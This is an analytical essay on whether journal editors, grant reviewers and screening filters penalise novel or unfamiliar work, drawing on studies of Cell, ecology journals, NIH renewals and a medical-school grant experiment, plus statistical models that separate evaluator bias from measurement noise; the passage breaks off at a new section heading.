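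Unusual combinations may not be the kind of novelty that critics of journals worry about. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) compares two types of paper among 41 million articles published between 1965 and 2020. Papers with unusual combinations attracted short bursts of attention, while *disruptive* papers, which later papers cite in place of earlier work, inspired research for much longer. The number of papers with highly unusual combinations grew rapidly over the period, while the number of highly disruptive ones stayed level. An editor could therefore welcome unusual combinations and still reject disruptive work. No measure settles whether this happens, because peer review is the procedure under test and, according to *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers*, also the only generally recognised way to judge novelty across disciplines.

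### Which papers ecology editors let through

Paine and Fox's survey of ecologists also supports this view, though it measured papers' later success rather than their novelty. Editors were only 23% as likely to desk-reject a future high-impact paper as an ordinary one, and they distinguished the two groups better when desk-rejecting papers than after peer review.

The 23% somewhat overstates the editors' foresight, because rejection itself made a paper less likely to succeed. Paine and Fox classified a submission as high-impact if its eventual citations placed it in the top tenth of papers in the journal it had been submitted to. But 78% of rejected manuscripts moved to journals with lower impact factors, and scientists tend to cite a paper more when it appears in a prominent journal. The comparison between the two stages is less affected, since papers rejected at either stage face the same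 handicap.

To address this difficulty, Paine and Fox also compared rejected papers with others in the journal that finally published them. Papers resubmitted to a journal of similar impact factor received 16% fewer citations than papers submitted there first. On a second measure, averaged across rejecting journals, rejected papers received 40% as many citations as the median paper in their final journal. Both results suggest that rejection helped predict how often a paper would be cited. On the second measure, though, desk rejections were no more accurate than rejections after review.

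They also report that 9.2% of rejected manuscripts became high-impact papers in the journal that eventually published them, and treat this as a low error rate. By definition, about 10% of any journal's papers are in its top tenth, so a rejected paper was about as likely to stand out as a randomly chosen paper in the journal that published it. This fits a system that sorts papers into roughly the right tier, but it is little evidence that editors can spot the exceptional ones.

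Because the survey didn't measure novelty, it is also possible that editors recognised most future successes and still did badly with the unfamiliar ones.

### Why surprising proposals do worse than surprising papers

Studies of grant competitions have often found a penalty for novel or risky work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes research that found this at the European Research Council. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Journal editors, reviewers don’t show bias against novelty* (2022), Teplitskiy warns that novel ideas may still fare badly at earlier stages, when it is much less certain that they will work.

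Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, explain how both patterns could arise from judges with no bias at all. They assume that scientists value a result by how much it changes beliefs. The value of an experiment before anyone has run it is then

expected value = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome) × (value of the change in belief it would cause).

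People judging a proposal don't yet have the results they would see in a finished paper, so they have to estimate how likely each outcome is from the same beliefs that the experiment might overturn.

Their example is a definitive test for life on Mars. Suppose 70% of scientists are almost certain that Mars is lifeless and 30% are almost certain that it isn't. Anyone surprised by the answer values it at 1, and everyone else values it at 0. A scientist in the majority expects a finished paper to surprise the other 30%, and so values the project at 0.3. A scientist in the minority values it at 0.7. Now suppose one of them applies for a grant, and each reviewer asks "what would I learn?" Every reviewer expects the test to confirm what they already believe and values the project at 0, even though the field is split and the test would settle the argument.

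The result changes if reviewers ask what their colleagues would learn. The majority then value the test at 0.3 and the minority at 0.7, for an average of (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.42. A funder could therefore change which projects win by asking reviewers a different question.

For less extreme beliefs, Gross and Bergstrom use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability someone gives a claim and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). They value a conclusive result by how much it reduces this score. For example, two proposals might each describe a conclusive experiment, one testing a claim that reviewers give a 20% chance of being true and the other a claim they give a 50% chance.

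| | Surprising claim (20%) | Open question (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the claim proves true | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Value if it proves false | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Value reviewers expect beforehand | 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 | 0.25 |

The reviewers fund the open question, although nobody in this example dislikes new ideas. But if someone runs the first experiment anyway and the claim is true, the finished paper is worth 0.64 to the same reviewers, more than twice as much as either result of the other project. A scientist who privately gives the surprising claim a 90% chance would expect a value of 0.58, but can give the reviewers that confidence only by producing the result.

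The argument has limits. When evidence is not conclusive and readers hold their beliefs very strongly, Gross and Bergstrom expect them to dismiss a surprising result as a fluke, so researchers gain nothing by finishing the most heretical papers. The model also treats each choice of project as a one-off and leaves out competition for limited grants or journal space. It defines novelty by how much a result surprises people, not by how unusual a paper's references are, so the pattern at *Cell* supports the model only indirectly, at best.

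The model also assumes that the judge takes in the evidence. Referees usually do, but an editor who reads only the abstract sees the surprising claim and little of the argument that might make it convincing. Although the paper is finished, that editor is partly in the position of someone judging a proposal. Screeners at funders' first stages, such as the triage at UKRI and CRANE, are entirely in that position, so on this account they would tend to reject surprising projects even if they were perfectly fair.

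### The manuscripts that nobody could trace

All the empirical evidence for this view is missing some of the rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed a published reference list to calculate novelty in most cases, so they had to look for a published version of each rejected manuscript. *Cell*'s publisher hired a contractor to search by title and author. The search failed for 46.1% of the manuscripts *Cell* had rejected, but only 4.9% of those it had accepted. For *Cell Reports*, the team received only the manuscripts that the contractor had found, and can't say how many are missing. Of the 44,350 submissions originally in the IOP files, 6,785 (15%) had enough data for the analysis.

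Missing manuscripts are harmless if the novel ones were as easy to trace as the rest. If they were harder to trace, the sample would contain too few novel rejections and editors would look kinder to novelty than they were. A made-up example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose editors send out exactly 30% of manuscripts whether or not they are novel, and researchers later trace 75% of those sent out. For desk rejections, they trace 60% of the least novel manuscripts but a smaller share of the most novel:

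| Share of novel desk rejections traced | Apparent advantage of novel manuscripts |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points |
| 47% | 5.7 points |
| 33% | 14.5 points |

A moderate difference in tracing could thus produce the whole 5.6-point advantage in the combined data. To produce the 14.5-point advantage at *Cell*, novel rejections would have to be little more than half as easy to trace as the others. That seems unlikely, so the *Cell* result is more robust than the overall one.

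We don't know whether novel papers are harder to trace after rejection. An author whose unusual paper fails several times may give up, or may rewrite it under a new title for a different audience. But an author with a bold idea may also be more determined to publish it. We do know that the papers that can be traced are not a random sample of those rejected. Teplitskiy, Chen and Rider, in *Geographical disparities in navigating rejection in science*, followed about 126,000 papers rejected by 62 physics journals and found that authors in Western countries were more likely to publish theirs eventually, and did so faster and with less revision.

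Revision can also make rejected papers seem less novel than they were. After a rejection, an author may recast the paper for a specialist journal and cite more of that field's literature, so the published version looks more conventional than the manuscript the editor saw. Teplitskiy and colleagues compared submitted and published versions of 2,778 *Cell* manuscripts and found a correlation of 0.75 between their novelty scores. Novelty at submission also predicted acceptance in that group. These results address much of the concern about revision, but not the problem of manuscripts for which no published version was found.

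Smaller studies have the same difficulty. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, Casnici, Grimaldo and colleagues (2017) traced 183 of 456 manuscripts that a journal of social simulation had rejected. Those that had reached other journals averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the journal's own articles. Only 6% of the traced manuscripts would have ranked among the journal's ten most cited articles of the year. Casnici and colleagues conclude that the journal lost few influential papers. That conclusion is reasonable for the 40% they traced, but any good paper whose author abandoned it after the rejection would be among the other 60%.

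Paine and Fox wrote only to researchers whose papers had eventually appeared in an indexed ecology journal, and 24% replied. Their survey therefore could not capture promising manuscripts that were desk-rejected and never reached such a journal. They suggest that the missing papers were probably the weakest, in which case the survey understates how well editors perform. But this assumes that failure to publish is a sign of low quality, and the dispute is about whether journals reject good unfamiliar work.

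### Editors with the time to judge

The clearest preference for novelty comes from *Cell*, where the first stage is neither cheap nor run by junior staff. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that *Cell* may be a relatively rare case in which editors have enough time and expertise to evaluate complex new ideas. They also suggest that a leading journal may favour unusual work to set itself apart from competitors, or because its readers are more tolerant of it.

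Paine and Fox found a similar gradient in ecology. Across journals, a doubling of the impact factor was associated with a 24% increase in how sharply editors distinguished future high-impact papers from ordinary ones. Paine and Fox suggest that prominent journals have larger editorial boards and can match each manuscript to an editor with suitable experience. But some of the most prominent journals did no better than much less prominent ones.

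Professional editors make a large share of the rejections that authors care about most. In-house staff turned away nearly 75% of submissions to *Science Advances* before peer review, and an even larger share at *Science* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026). Evidence from *Cell* is relevant to journals like these, but much less informative about a volunteer editor with a few minutes for each abstract, or a funder's screening program. The 47 physics journals are probably closer to ordinary practice, and there the desk advantage of novel work likely fell between slightly below zero and almost 9 points. This fits a modest preference for novelty or none, and makes a large penalty unlikely for the manuscripts that the team could trace.

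## The view that experts are harder on novelty than the first stage

At the 49 journals in Teplitskiy's study, editors tended to favour novelty while outside reviewers were roughly neutral. A third, stronger view is that experts account for most rejections of unfamiliar work. If so, improving the first stage would help little, because experts would reject most of the extra unfamiliar work it let through.

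If experts are harder on novelty than the first stage, the benefit of improving the first stage depends on how harsh they are. Suppose a first stage raises its recall on good unfamiliar proposals from 50% to 90%. If the experts recognise 90% of those they see, the share that survives both stages rises from 45% to 81%. If they recognise only 20%, it rises from 10% to 18%, a much smaller gain that still means 80% more good unfamiliar proposals get through. The first stage would be irrelevant only if experts rejected nearly everything unfamiliar.

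### A grant competition with randomly assigned judges

The main evidence comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school received 150 short proposals for research on an endocrine (hormonal) disease. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators and gave each of them 15 randomly chosen proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs, or about 14 per proposal. Evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it. They scored its likely impact from 1 to 10, and the 12 proposals with the best averages won $2,500 each and a better chance at later grants worth $1 million in total.

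All the evaluators were accomplished scientists, averaging 101 publications, but only about a third had published on the disease. The team chose the others from outside the field to compare specialists with experts who knew the topic less well.

A professional librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical subject terms, about 12 on average. The team defined novelty as the share of pairs of these terms that had never appeared together in PubMed, which then held some 22 million articles. Twelve terms make 66 pairs, so a proposal with ten new pairs would have a novelty of 15%. The proposals ranged from 0 to 47%. The experiment measured novelty and the experts' verdicts, but it had no first-stage filter and no data on how the research turned out.

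### What novelty cost a proposal

Boudreau and colleagues estimate that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this penalty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores, so evaluators seem to have preferred a modest amount of novelty.

The estimate is less secure than the random assignment might suggest, because the team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. It therefore had to adjust for the proposal's topic and format and for the author's record. It had the necessary data only for authors at the medical school, who accounted for 689 of the 2,130 pairings. At 14 evaluators each, that is roughly 50 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. The raw correlation between novelty and score was only −0.03.

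An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), gives a smaller estimate based on all 150 proposals. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered the score by 0.24 points, which would move a proposal down about seven places in the ranking. Across the whole range of novelty, the score falls by about one point, less than half the later figure.

We can translate this smaller estimate into chances of winning by assuming that proposals' average scores follow a bell curve. A proposal with an 8% chance of finishing in the top 12 would have about a 6% chance if it were one standard deviation more novel. But if that proposal had no new pairs of terms to begin with, and became as novel as the most novel one in the competition, its chance would fall below 2%. On these figures, experts penalise moderately novel ideas only mildly, and the view is close to right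 just for the most unusual ones. (The penalty appeared even though the organisers had encouraged "out of the box" proposals.)

### Why specialists gave lower scores

Evaluators in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. The team measured closeness by comparing a proposal's subject terms with those of the evaluator's publications. Scores were 0.86 to 1.10 points higher for the most distant pairings than for the closest. Because proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, this is good evidence that closeness itself lowered the scores.

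This effect differs from the novelty penalty because a proposal's novelty is the same for every evaluator, while its closeness to their own work varies, even on a well-worn subject. The result also runs against the common intuition that people prefer ideas they already know, which Greul, Schweisfurth and Raasch propose in *Does familiarity with an idea bias its evaluation?*

Closeness had a large effect on the order of proposals. When the team ranked the proposals using only the closest specialists' scores, the average proposal moved 31.8 places from its position in the full panel's ranking. Two unrelated rankings of 150 items would differ by about 50 places on average. Times Higher Education reported the 31.8 figure as a drop of about 30 places for proposals in an evaluator's specialism, but it counts moves both up and down.

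Boudreau and colleagues attribute both effects to limits on what evaluators can understand. Specialists notice more about a proposal in their own field, and if its merits are obvious to everyone, most of what only specialists notice will be problems. Even specialists may misjudge a very novel proposal, because they have to extrapolate from knowledge that may not apply to it.

The team also checked for other explanations. If specialists had been protecting their own research from competitors, they should have been especially hard on novel proposals close to their own work, but the data showed no such pattern. If evaluators had merely been less certain about novel proposals, their scores should have been more scattered, and they weren't. Doubts about feasibility accounted for only 23% of the novelty penalty in the 2012 analysis. The team couldn't rule out that very novel proposals really are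 worse on average. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, even unbiased reviewers would mark down surprising proposals.

The two effects don't combine to support the view. Distant evaluators were more generous overall, but they penalised novelty about as much as close ones did. If everyone penalises novelty equally, specialists' extra severity doesn't push novel proposals down the ranking. However, the comparison was imprecise and could have missed a sizeable difference. The 2012 analysis offers the view some support, since the most widely published evaluators penalised novelty more than others did (though slightly less when the proposal was close to their own work). The study did not include lay readers or hurried generalists, so it doesn't show whether a typical first stage would have penalised novelty less.

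### Evidence from other panels

Panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) also appear to penalise risky work. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined the renewal of more than 100,000 grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how disruptive the research was and how far the scientist had moved from earlier topics. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed markedly less often, and the penalty tended to be larger for more novel research.

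However, a panel had already approved a first grant for each of these projects. A proposal from Brookings (2023) lists the treatment of first applications as a question for further research. Risky projects also fail more often, which may give a panel a fair reason not to renew them.

The breadth of an expert's knowledge may matter more than its depth. *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation* (2023) reports that evaluators with expertise in only one of a problem's two fields preferred feasible, less novel solutions, and that this preference was weaker among evaluators who knew both fields. Their written comments suggest a reason, since those who knew one field concentrated on the details of components while those who knew both considered the design as a whole.

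Other work casts doubt on the idea that experts are conservative by nature. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists prefer to fund projects that divide reviewers, and that this preference is strongest among those with the most expertise on a proposal. That may not help novel proposals much, since evaluators at the medical school disagreed no more about them than about others. *Do you see what I see?* suggests that findings on expertise are inconsistent because researchers have confused being an expert with having to make the decision. If responsibility for the decision makes people cautious, it would also make an editor or programme officer cautious at the first stage.

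### An AI interview as the first stage

If experts are more conservative than the first stage, it might widen their choice by sending them candidates they would otherwise never see. The best test of this comes from hiring. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran two randomised experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform that two of them are affiliated with.

In the larger experiment, the platform advertised a job for a junior web developer and received 36,838 applications. After removing people who had applied more than once, the researchers had 34,493 applicants. They sent 8,957 of them straight to recruiters, who saw each applicant's résumé and a keyword-matching score. They invited the other 25,536 to a 30–40 minute interview with a language model about the skills the job required, and the model produced a report for the recruiters. Recruiters chose 35 finalists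 from each group, and a hiring manager interviewed them without knowing which group they came from.

The smaller experiment covered 1,108 people who had all completed the AI interview. Some recruiters saw the reports and others saw only résumés and scores, so any difference must have come from the information recruiters saw, not from who was willing to be interviewed.

| Experiment | Finalists | Passed, résumé only | Passed, with AI interview | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
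|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hiring process | 70 | 34% | 54% | 15% |
| Same pool, report shown or hidden | 140 | 29% | 46% | 3% |

The 54% and 34% represent 19 and 12 people out of 35, a difference of only seven people. The smaller experiment is better evidence that the interview helped. The résumé score was also a weak comparison, because about an eighth of applicants in the larger experiment got the highest score. More than a thousand people in the résumé group were therefore tied for 35 places.

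Still, the improvement plausibly came from new evidence that the AI interview gathered. Aka and colleagues used past data from the platform to compare predictions of who would pass the final interview. For junior roles, a model with conventional information ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 62% of the time, and adding the AI interview raised this to 79%. For other roles, the figure rose from 78% to 86%. The interview helped more for junior roles, where résumés were less informative, which suggests that a first stage can do better with unfamiliar items by gathering new evidence about them.

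The AI route did favour people with fewer credentials. The third of interviewees who gained most when ranked by interview instead of résumé averaged 2.7 years of experience, while the third who lost most averaged 5.6. Their average résumé scores were 72.0 and 97.6, but part of that gap arises because only people who start low in the résumé ranking have much room to rise. Among the finalists in the larger experiment, the difference in résumé scores was about three points.

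An applicant with few credentials isn't necessarily novel, though. The interview tested three standard web-development skills, and to pass, applicants needed at least a middling level in all three and two years of relevant experience. This process could help someone with a thin résumé and conventional skills, but probably not someone with an unusual background and different skills.

The interview itself also acted as a filter, because three-quarters of the people invited never completed it and recruiters in practice ignored them. Aka and colleagues found that dropping out had little to do with an applicant's predicted chance of passing, so the process must have lost many capable people. The pass rates don't reflect this loss because they measure only the share of finalists who satisfied the hiring manager. Calculating recall would require knowing how many of the thousands of other applicants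 would have done so too.

### When experts' verdicts are the yardstick

The hiring manager's verdict is only an expert's opinion, and Aka and colleagues had no data on how well anyone did the job. Stanford Impact Labs, a research funder at Stanford University, met the same problem when it tested AI on grant applications. Its report, *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* (2026), describes the usual process, in which generalist readers shortlist about 15 of more than 70 letters of interest a year and subject experts then examine the shortlist. In the test, AI agents wrote analyses of each proposal and ranked all the proposals through more than a thousand pairwise comparisons.

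On more than 200 applications from four years of past decisions, the AI matched the generalists at spotting the proposals that the funder had eventually backed, but it shortlisted slightly different projects. Stanford Impact Labs considers the differences "not necessarily concerning", since the AI might have spotted something that people missed. It acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for the right shortlist and that the AI's choices might affect some fields or methods more than others.

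We can't use past funding decisions to judge whether the AI's different choices were better. Subject experts normally saw only the proposals that the generalists had shortlisted, so a good proposal that the generalists left out had little chance of funding. If the AI picked such a proposal, that choice wouldn't count in its favor in the test. The funder also didn't measure novelty, so we don't know whether the AI's extra choices were more or less unusual than the generalists'.

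Even if experts had examined every proposal, their approval would be a poor measure of merit if they shared a bias against novelty. Suppose that experts approve 80% of good familiar proposals but only 40% of good unfamiliar ones, and that two first stages each send them ten good proposals:

| | Good familiar proposals sent | Good unfamiliar proposals sent | Approvals expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage A | 9 | 1 | 7.6 |
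| First stage B | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |

Both filters did equally well, but A looks better if they are judged by their agreement with experts, and a funder using that measure would pick it. A funder that trained a program on past approvals would teach it to send experts fewer unfamiliar proposals. Either way, the experts' bias would affect which proposals reached them.

The medical experiment has a similar problem. Boudreau and colleagues compared evaluators with one another without knowing the proposals' true quality, so they couldn't establish which evaluators were right. If a more lenient first stage sends experts more unfamiliar work and they reject most of it, their rejections alone don't show that the work was bad.

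## Can uncertainty alone shut out unfamiliar items?

Unfamiliar items could do badly at the first stage even if nobody disliked novelty, because they are harder to judge than familiar ones. That extra uncertainty can keep good items out or let too many weak ones in, depending on how the judge handles it.

Economists developed this idea to explain hiring. In 1972, Edmund Phelps described unprejudiced employers who treat two groups of applicants differently because a test measures skill more accurately in one group than in the other. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977), Aigner and Cain point out that unequal accuracy doesn't by itself lower a group's average pay. If employers pay people according to their predicted skill, high scorers in the less predictable group earn less than equally high scorers in the other group, but low scorers earn more, so the differences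 cancel out.

Uncertainty alone can shut out a group if employers hire only from the top. In an extreme example from Aigner and Cain, two groups have the same skills, but a test measures skill perfectly in one group and not at all in the other. An employer who hires only people with above-average predicted skill takes half of the first group and nobody from the second. An admission filter also takes only from the top, and its judge may assess some groups less reliably than others. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) suggests that interviewers judge candidates more confidently when they are familiar with the candidates' group.

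### A judge with no preference

Let *q* be an item's true quality, and suppose it follows the same bell curve for familiar and unfamiliar items, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An item with *q* = 2 is then better than about 98% of the pool. The judge sees only a score,

*s* = *q* + *e*,

where *e* is an error that averages zero. The standard deviation of the error, σ, is 0.5 for familiar items and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones, which make up a tenth of the pool. The filter has room for about 10% of all items.

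The simplest judge takes scores at face value and passes everything above 1.5. If errors are unrelated to quality, the two variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²). That is 1.12 for familiar items and 1.80 for unfamiliar ones. Writing Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the share of items that pass is

1 − Φ(1.5 ÷ √(1 + σ²)).

The cut-off is 1.34 standard deviations above the mean for familiar items and 0.83 for unfamiliar ones, so 9% of familiar items and 20% of unfamiliar ones pass. About 10% of all items pass (0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 20%).

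This judge admits too many unfamiliar items but still misses many of the best. An excellent item (*q* = 2) passes unless its error is below −0.5, so its chance of passing is Φ(0.5 ÷ σ), or 84% if it is familiar and 63% if it is unfamiliar. Most of the extra unfamiliar items are mediocre ones that scored too high by chance. The unfamiliar items that pass have an average quality of 0.77, compared with 1.61 for the familiar ones.

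In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) prove that filters in such models generally over-admit the group that is harder to judge if they pass less than half of the pool and take scores at face value. They call the unequal noise "implicit variance" because judges often don't know about it.

The result complicates the evidence that *Cell*'s editors preferred novel manuscripts at the desk. In the model, a judge with no preference for novelty produces a gap of 11 percentage points, close to the 14.5 points at *Cell*. But noise in desk decisions doesn't easily explain why the same editors also favoured novel manuscripts in their final decisions, among manuscripts with equally good reviews.

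### Discounting uncertain scores

A more sophisticated judge knows that a high score for an unfamiliar item is often luck. Quality contributes 1 of the 1 + σ² units of variance in the scores, so the average quality of items with score *s* is

predicted quality = *s* ÷ (1 + σ²).

A score of 3 predicts a quality of 2.4 for a familiar item but only 0.92 for an unfamiliar one. If the judge ranks items by predicted quality, a cut-off of 1.1 again passes about 10% of all items. To reach it, a familiar item needs a score of 1.1 × 1.25 = 1.375, which is 1.23 standard deviations above its group's mean, and 11% of familiar items pass. An unfamiliar item needs 1.1 × 3.25 = 3.575, which is 1.98 standard deviations above its group's mean, and only 2% pass.

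An excellent familiar item passes unless an error counts against it by more than 0.625, so it passes 89% of the time. An excellent unfamiliar item passes only if an error favors it by at least 1.575, just over one standard deviation, which happens 15% of the time. This judge has no bias in the ordinary sense and makes the best possible prediction for every item, yet it rejects most of the excellent unfamiliar ones.

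*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) finds the same pattern in a model of college admissions. A college can correct for references that it knows are too harsh on one group, but it can't recover information that the references don't contain. Highly skilled students from the group with less informative applications are therefore less likely to get in. This disadvantage shrinks for the most exceptional students. In the example here, an unfamiliar item with *q* = 4 would pass 61% of the time, but only about one item in 30,000 is that good.

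Better information helps more. If the judge averaged two independent scores for each unfamiliar item instead of relying on one, the error variance would halve. With the same cut-off for predicted quality, the excellent unfamiliar item's chance of passing would rise from 15% to 38%.

Even a judge who doesn't know the average quality of the pool can have reason to discount uncertain items. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) studies how to limit the worst-case loss when choosing a treatment after a trial. With three or more treatments and unequal variances, the best rule requires stronger evidence for a treatment with a noisier estimate. With only two, it picks the one with the better result.

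Risk aversion makes unfamiliar items even less likely to pass. Aigner and Cain consider employers who subtract a further amount in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test. In this model, that uncertainty is σ² ÷ (1 + σ²), or 0.20 for familiar items and 0.69 for unfamiliar ones. If the judge subtracts half of these amounts, fewer than 1% of unfamiliar items pass, and the excellent unfamiliar item's chance drops to 6%. Aigner and Cain doubt that risk aversion has a large effect on wages, partly because big firms can spread the risk over many workers. A journal can also spread its risk over many papers, although an individual editor may still fear being blamed for one bad choice.

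*Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* found that, in mock evaluations of grant proposals, a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. This fits the discounting judge better than the face-value judge. But the finding concerns reviewers rather than first-stage filters, and a risk that a reviewer notices isn't the same as uncertainty in the reviewer's own judgement.

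The model's 2% also depends on the assumption that unfamiliar items vary in quality no more than familiar ones. If the standard deviation of unfamiliar items' quality were about a third larger, at 1.34, their high scores would be more believable and the discounting judge would pass 11% of each group. The citation records of novel papers suggest that the quality of these papers may vary more.

### How competition changes the result

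The two judges differ more as places become scarcer. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, describe a model by Cornell and Welch in which employers get more information about one group. As the number of candidates per job grows, the probability that this group fills every job approaches one. If the filter passed 1% of items instead of 10%, the discounting judge would pass about 1.1% of familiar items and 0.01% of unfamiliar ones. More than half of the items the face-value judge passed would be unfamiliar.

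Both results reverse if the filter passes more than half of the pool. Emelianov and colleagues explain that noisy scores produce more apparent failures as well as more apparent geniuses, so a face-value judge who removes only the worst items will remove too many with noisy scores. At the median ecology journal's desk-rejection rate of about 16%, a face-value judge would reject 26% of unfamiliar items and 15% of familiar ones, while a discounting judge would reject 6% and 17%. We therefore can't infer from lenient journals how a very selective one treats unfamiliar work, even if their editors think the same way.

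### The best rule when an expert comes next

If the first stage made the final decision, discounting would be the best rule, because it maximizes the average quality of the items that pass. But an expert can reject mediocre items later. If the expert wants only items with *q* above 2, the first stage should rank items by their chance of being that good. Of two items with the same mediocre predicted quality, the unfamiliar one should then rank higher, because its greater uncertainty makes it more likely to turn out excellent.

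After seeing the score, the judge's remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(σ² ÷ (1 + σ²)), or 0.45 for familiar items and 0.83 for unfamiliar ones. The chance that an item is excellent is therefore

1 − Φ((2 − predicted quality) ÷ remaining standard deviation).

To fill 10% of the places, the judge passes every item with at least a 3.6% chance. That means a score of 1.49 for familiar items and 1.63 for unfamiliar ones, which is close to taking scores at face value. The table also includes a quota that passes the top tenth of each group:

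| Rule | Familiar items passed | Unfamiliar items passed | Excellent familiar item passes | Excellent unfamiliar item passes | Average quality of passed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 9% | 20% | 84% | 63% | 1.45 |
| Discounting | 11% | 2% | 89% | 15% | 1.53 |
| Equal quota | 10% | 10% | 87% | 42% | 1.51 |
| Chance of excellence | 9% | 18% | 84% | 60% | 1.46 |

Compared with discounting, the quota nearly triples the excellent unfamiliar item's chance and lowers average quality by only 0.02. Emelianov and colleagues prove that an equal quota always gives higher average quality than face-value ranking in single-stage selection. Their later paper, *On fair selection in the presence of implicit and differential variance* (2022), shows that a quota lowers quality if the judge knows how noisy the scores are and can discount them correctly, but that the loss is bounded.

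The quota doesn't always improve selection when there are two stages. Emelianov and colleagues modelled a first stage followed by an expert who sees true quality. The quota improved the final selection when the shortlist was either only slightly longer than the number of places or very long. In between, it could do somewhat worse than face-value ranking, because it removed some long shots that the expert could have judged accurately.

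An editor who marks down papers because their quality is uncertain may therefore be applying a good rule for final decisions too early. This assumes that the expert recognises excellent unfamiliar work.

### Telling bias from noise

Now suppose that the judge also has a real dislike of novelty and subtracts a penalty *b* from the score of every unfamiliar item. For a face-value judge with cut-off *c*, an unfamiliar item of quality *q* passes with probability

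Φ((*q* − *b* − *c*) ÷ σ).

A larger penalty and a larger error can both lower an excellent item's chance of passing, so we can't tell from a single pass rate which is responsible. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* discusses the same difficulty in experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's group. James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had shown that such experiments can find discrimination where none exists, or miss it where it does, if the characteristics employers can't see vary more in one group than in the other.

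Neumark's solution is to vary the quality of the applications. Applied to this model, an experimenter would submit familiar and unfamiliar items at several known levels of quality. In the next table, one face-value judge has only the extra noise for unfamiliar items, while another judges both kinds equally accurately but subtracts a third of a point from unfamiliar ones:

| True quality | Familiar item passes | Unfamiliar, noise only | Unfamiliar, penalty only |
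|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 37% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 63% | 63% |

An experiment that used only excellent items would find the same disadvantage whether noise or a penalty caused it. Including weaker items makes the difference obvious, because noise helps a weak unfamiliar item and a penalty hurts it. Neumark's method assumes that a given improvement in quality raises the judge's opinion equally for familiar and unfamiliar papers, which may be untrue if the judge can't recognise what makes an unfamiliar paper better.

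Ordinary records might also help tell noise from a penalty if they include scores. Noise spreads out the scores of unfamiliar items, while a penalty lowers them all. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) compares models of both kinds by how well they fit whole distributions of scores. But a lower average could mean that the unfamiliar items really were worse, and most editors don't record scores.

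The discounting judge is harder to distinguish from a prejudiced one. Discounting puts the cut-offs at 1.375 for familiar items and 3.575 for unfamiliar ones, so a prejudiced judge who took scores at face value but subtracted 2.2 points from every unfamiliar item would make the same decisions. The two judges would differ only if the number of places changed. If there were room for half of the familiar items, the discounting judge would also pass half of the unfamiliar ones, but the prejudiced judge would pass only 11%. A penalty for novelty that persists when places are plentiful is therefore better evidence of dislike than one seen only at very selective journals.

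Another approach is to look at how items turn out after they pass. A discounting judge with no further bias requires the same predicted quality of familiar and unfamiliar items, so those that barely pass should average 1.1 in both groups. If the judge also subtracts *b* from the predicted quality of unfamiliar items, the unfamiliar items that barely pass will average 1.1 + *b*, and the difference between the groups measures the penalty.

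Without records of which items barely passed, researchers often compare groups by the average outcome of all the items that passed. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, explain why this can mislead. Two groups held to the same standard can have different averages because one has more members far above the cut-off. They analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that this problem produces misleading results in practice.

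Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, therefore conclude that a group faced a higher standard only if it both passes less often than another group and has members who do better once they pass. They prove that this conclusion is correct under a condition that usually holds when the two groups are about equally hard to judge.

That condition fails in this model, but the test still works fairly well for a selective filter. With no extra penalty, unfamiliar items pass less often than familiar ones, and those that pass are slightly worse on average (1.31 against 1.53), so the test is inconclusive. With a penalty of 0.5 in predicted quality, only 0.2% of unfamiliar items pass, but their average rises to 1.76, and the test correctly indicates that they faced a higher standard. It does not detect penalties below about 0.25. For a lenient filter that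 passes 84% of items, the test gives the wrong result even without a penalty. Familiar items pass slightly less often than unfamiliar ones and do better afterwards, so the test wrongly indicates that familiar items faced the higher standard.

### When several readers vote

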